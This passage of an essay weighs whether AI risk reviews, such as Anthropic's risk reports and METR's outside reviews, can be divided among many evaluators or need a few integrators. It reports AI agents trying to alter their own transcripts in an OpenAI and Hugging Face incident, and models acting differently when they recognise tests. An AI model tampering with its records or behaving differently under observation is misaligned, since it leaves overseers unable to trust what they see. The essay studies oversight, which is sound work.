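It also means that neither team now expects its main contribution to be a complete account of how a model works. Soares thought that a "large army" of people could study an artificial mind once researchers had the right tools. A large group could already do some useful work, but for now a company that must decide about a model within months has to rely on partial explanations.

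### Combining the findings

Somebody has to turn all this into a judgement about whether the model is too dangerous to use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that undiscovered severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour in general. A third is that Anthropic has considered the right threats.

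Anthropic could assign a different person to each claim, but the claims are not independent. If the models are better at acting covertly than people think, they may also have hidden misalignment from the alignment assessment, and the monitoring meant to prevent harm may work less well.

Suppose three specialists each study one safeguard and find that it would fail in 10% of dangerous cases. If the failures are unrelated, all three safeguards fail together in only 0.1% of cases. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from a cause common to all three, such as the model's ability to detect when people are watching it, they fail together in about 5% of cases, or fifty times as often. Each specialist's figure is correct in both situations, so somebody has to understand why each safeguard fails to know which total is right.

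Findings in one area can change the judgement in another. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", mainly because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain about how its models behave. If only the security specialists had discussed those incidents, the alignment researchers might have kept the old rating, much as groups in the hidden-profile experiments failed to use facts that only one member knew.

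Few people do this work of integration. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report of this kind, concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models was very low but not completely negligible. Four people wrote it, two colleagues reviewed it, and METR reviewed it separately. More authors could have drafted sections or checked figures, but anyone who shared responsibility for the conclusion would have had to learn the whole argument first.

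### What can a small outside group do?

Outsiders can repeat the integration to see whether they reach the same conclusion. In Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three people at METR assessed the case Anthropic made in August. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

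Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Three people were enough to see that the conclusion could be right even though much of the argument for it was weak. An integrator's job is to notice this kind of problem, which specialists who each checked separate claims might have missed.

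METR had done something similar with Anthropic's previous risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Its reviewers also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", a mistake that any careful reader could have caught. But to judge the conclusion, the reviewers also used evidence that a newcomer who had read only the report would not have had, including METR's own tests of the model.

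The October review appeared about two months after Anthropic's report, and by then Anthropic had released both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. With more staff, METR might have published sooner, for instance if one team had not had to finish another project first. But thirty reviewers would have had the same report to work from as the three did, and splitting it into thirty parts would have made the connections between its claims harder to see.

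### Too few people or too little access?

A review may be inadequate because it had too few reviewers or because they lacked access to the evidence they needed. Hiring more reviewers solves only the first problem, because the new reviewers would lack the same evidence.

The internal version of Anthropic's report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version could not have discovered this, however many of them there were.

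METR had much more access when it reviewed another section of the same report. Anthropic shared a private version, along with extensive other data on how much AI was speeding up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models could plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July. The two reviews dealt with different questions, so we can't tell how much the October reviewers would have gained from the same access. Still, judging how fast a company's research is moving depends on data that only the company has.

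The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident faced a stricter limit. According to Henry, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the message board the AI agents had used. The agents had tried to find ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale changes in about 7% of those it evaluated. It could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Twice as many investigators could have read the transcripts more carefully, but they still could not have questioned the main model involved. METR was unable to question it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

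Outside reviewers are also scarce. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a one-month assessment of the risk that AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. With more evaluators, such groups could study more companies and return to each more often. The companies could make better use of the extra people by giving them fuller access.

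### Learning about a model before it is finished

Amodei proposes giving outsiders more access and more time by embedding a team of evaluators from organisations such as METR in every leading AI company. The evaluators would have ongoing access similar to that of employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors.

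Because embedded evaluators can study the training process, they can begin before a model exists in its final form. Suppose that outsiders need twelve weeks to understand a model well enough to judge its risks. They spend four weeks learning how the company trains its models, three studying versions saved during training, and five on the finished model. If they start on the day training ends, the company has to wait twelve weeks. If they already work there, they can do the first seven weeks' work during training, and the company waits only five. (These figures are again illustrative.)

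The work still takes twelve weeks and nobody has divided it any further, but it overlaps with training. If most of the twelve weeks consist of steps that people must take in order, the overlap saves the company more time than doubling the staff would. The last five weeks of work would still not fit in a 14-day waiting period but would fit in a 60-day one.

Evaluators who talk to the researchers every day could also pick up some of what the researchers know but don't write down, as the scientists did when they visited a laboratory with a working laser. They might notice when a change to a training method undermines an old test. They also wouldn't have to relearn the company's tools for every model.

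However, findings about an unfinished model may not hold for the finished one, especially if the last stages of training change how it behaves. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also come to share its blind spots. The company could reduce this risk by asking outsiders to attack the model and question the evaluators' conclusions. Each company would need its own embedded team, since people who understand how Anthropic trains its models would still have much to learn at OpenAI. That is a good reason to train more evaluators now.

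The table compares how well the main tasks in a review can be divided.

| Task | How well it divides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and cybersecurity tests | Very well between fields, and well within them until every test has someone to run it. Reassuring results depend on the model not having held back. | Anthropic tests each field separately for Opus 5.5. METR ran five tasks in ten business days. |
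| Attacks on safeguards | Very well, though each extra person finds less that is new. | Hundreds of people contributed to the bug bounties that Anthropic used as a standard. |
| Searching records for incidents | Almost perfectly, once somebody has chosen the right records. | Anthropic missed an incident because its first search left out some transcripts. |
| Assessing alignment | Partly. Many people can write and run scenarios, but they need others to find out whether the model recognises a test. | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its suspicion of a test, as Henry describes. Three of four teams found a hidden objective. |
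| Interpretability | Well across neurons, prompts or incidents, but poorly within a single explanation. | Larger models use more neurons per token, according to inneratom-ai. Lindsey describes a shift towards narrower questions. |
| Final risk judgement | Poorly. Others can check parts of it, but each person responsible for the conclusion has to know the whole argument. | Four people wrote the report by Bowman and colleagues, and three wrote METR's October review. No study has compared small and large groups at this task. |
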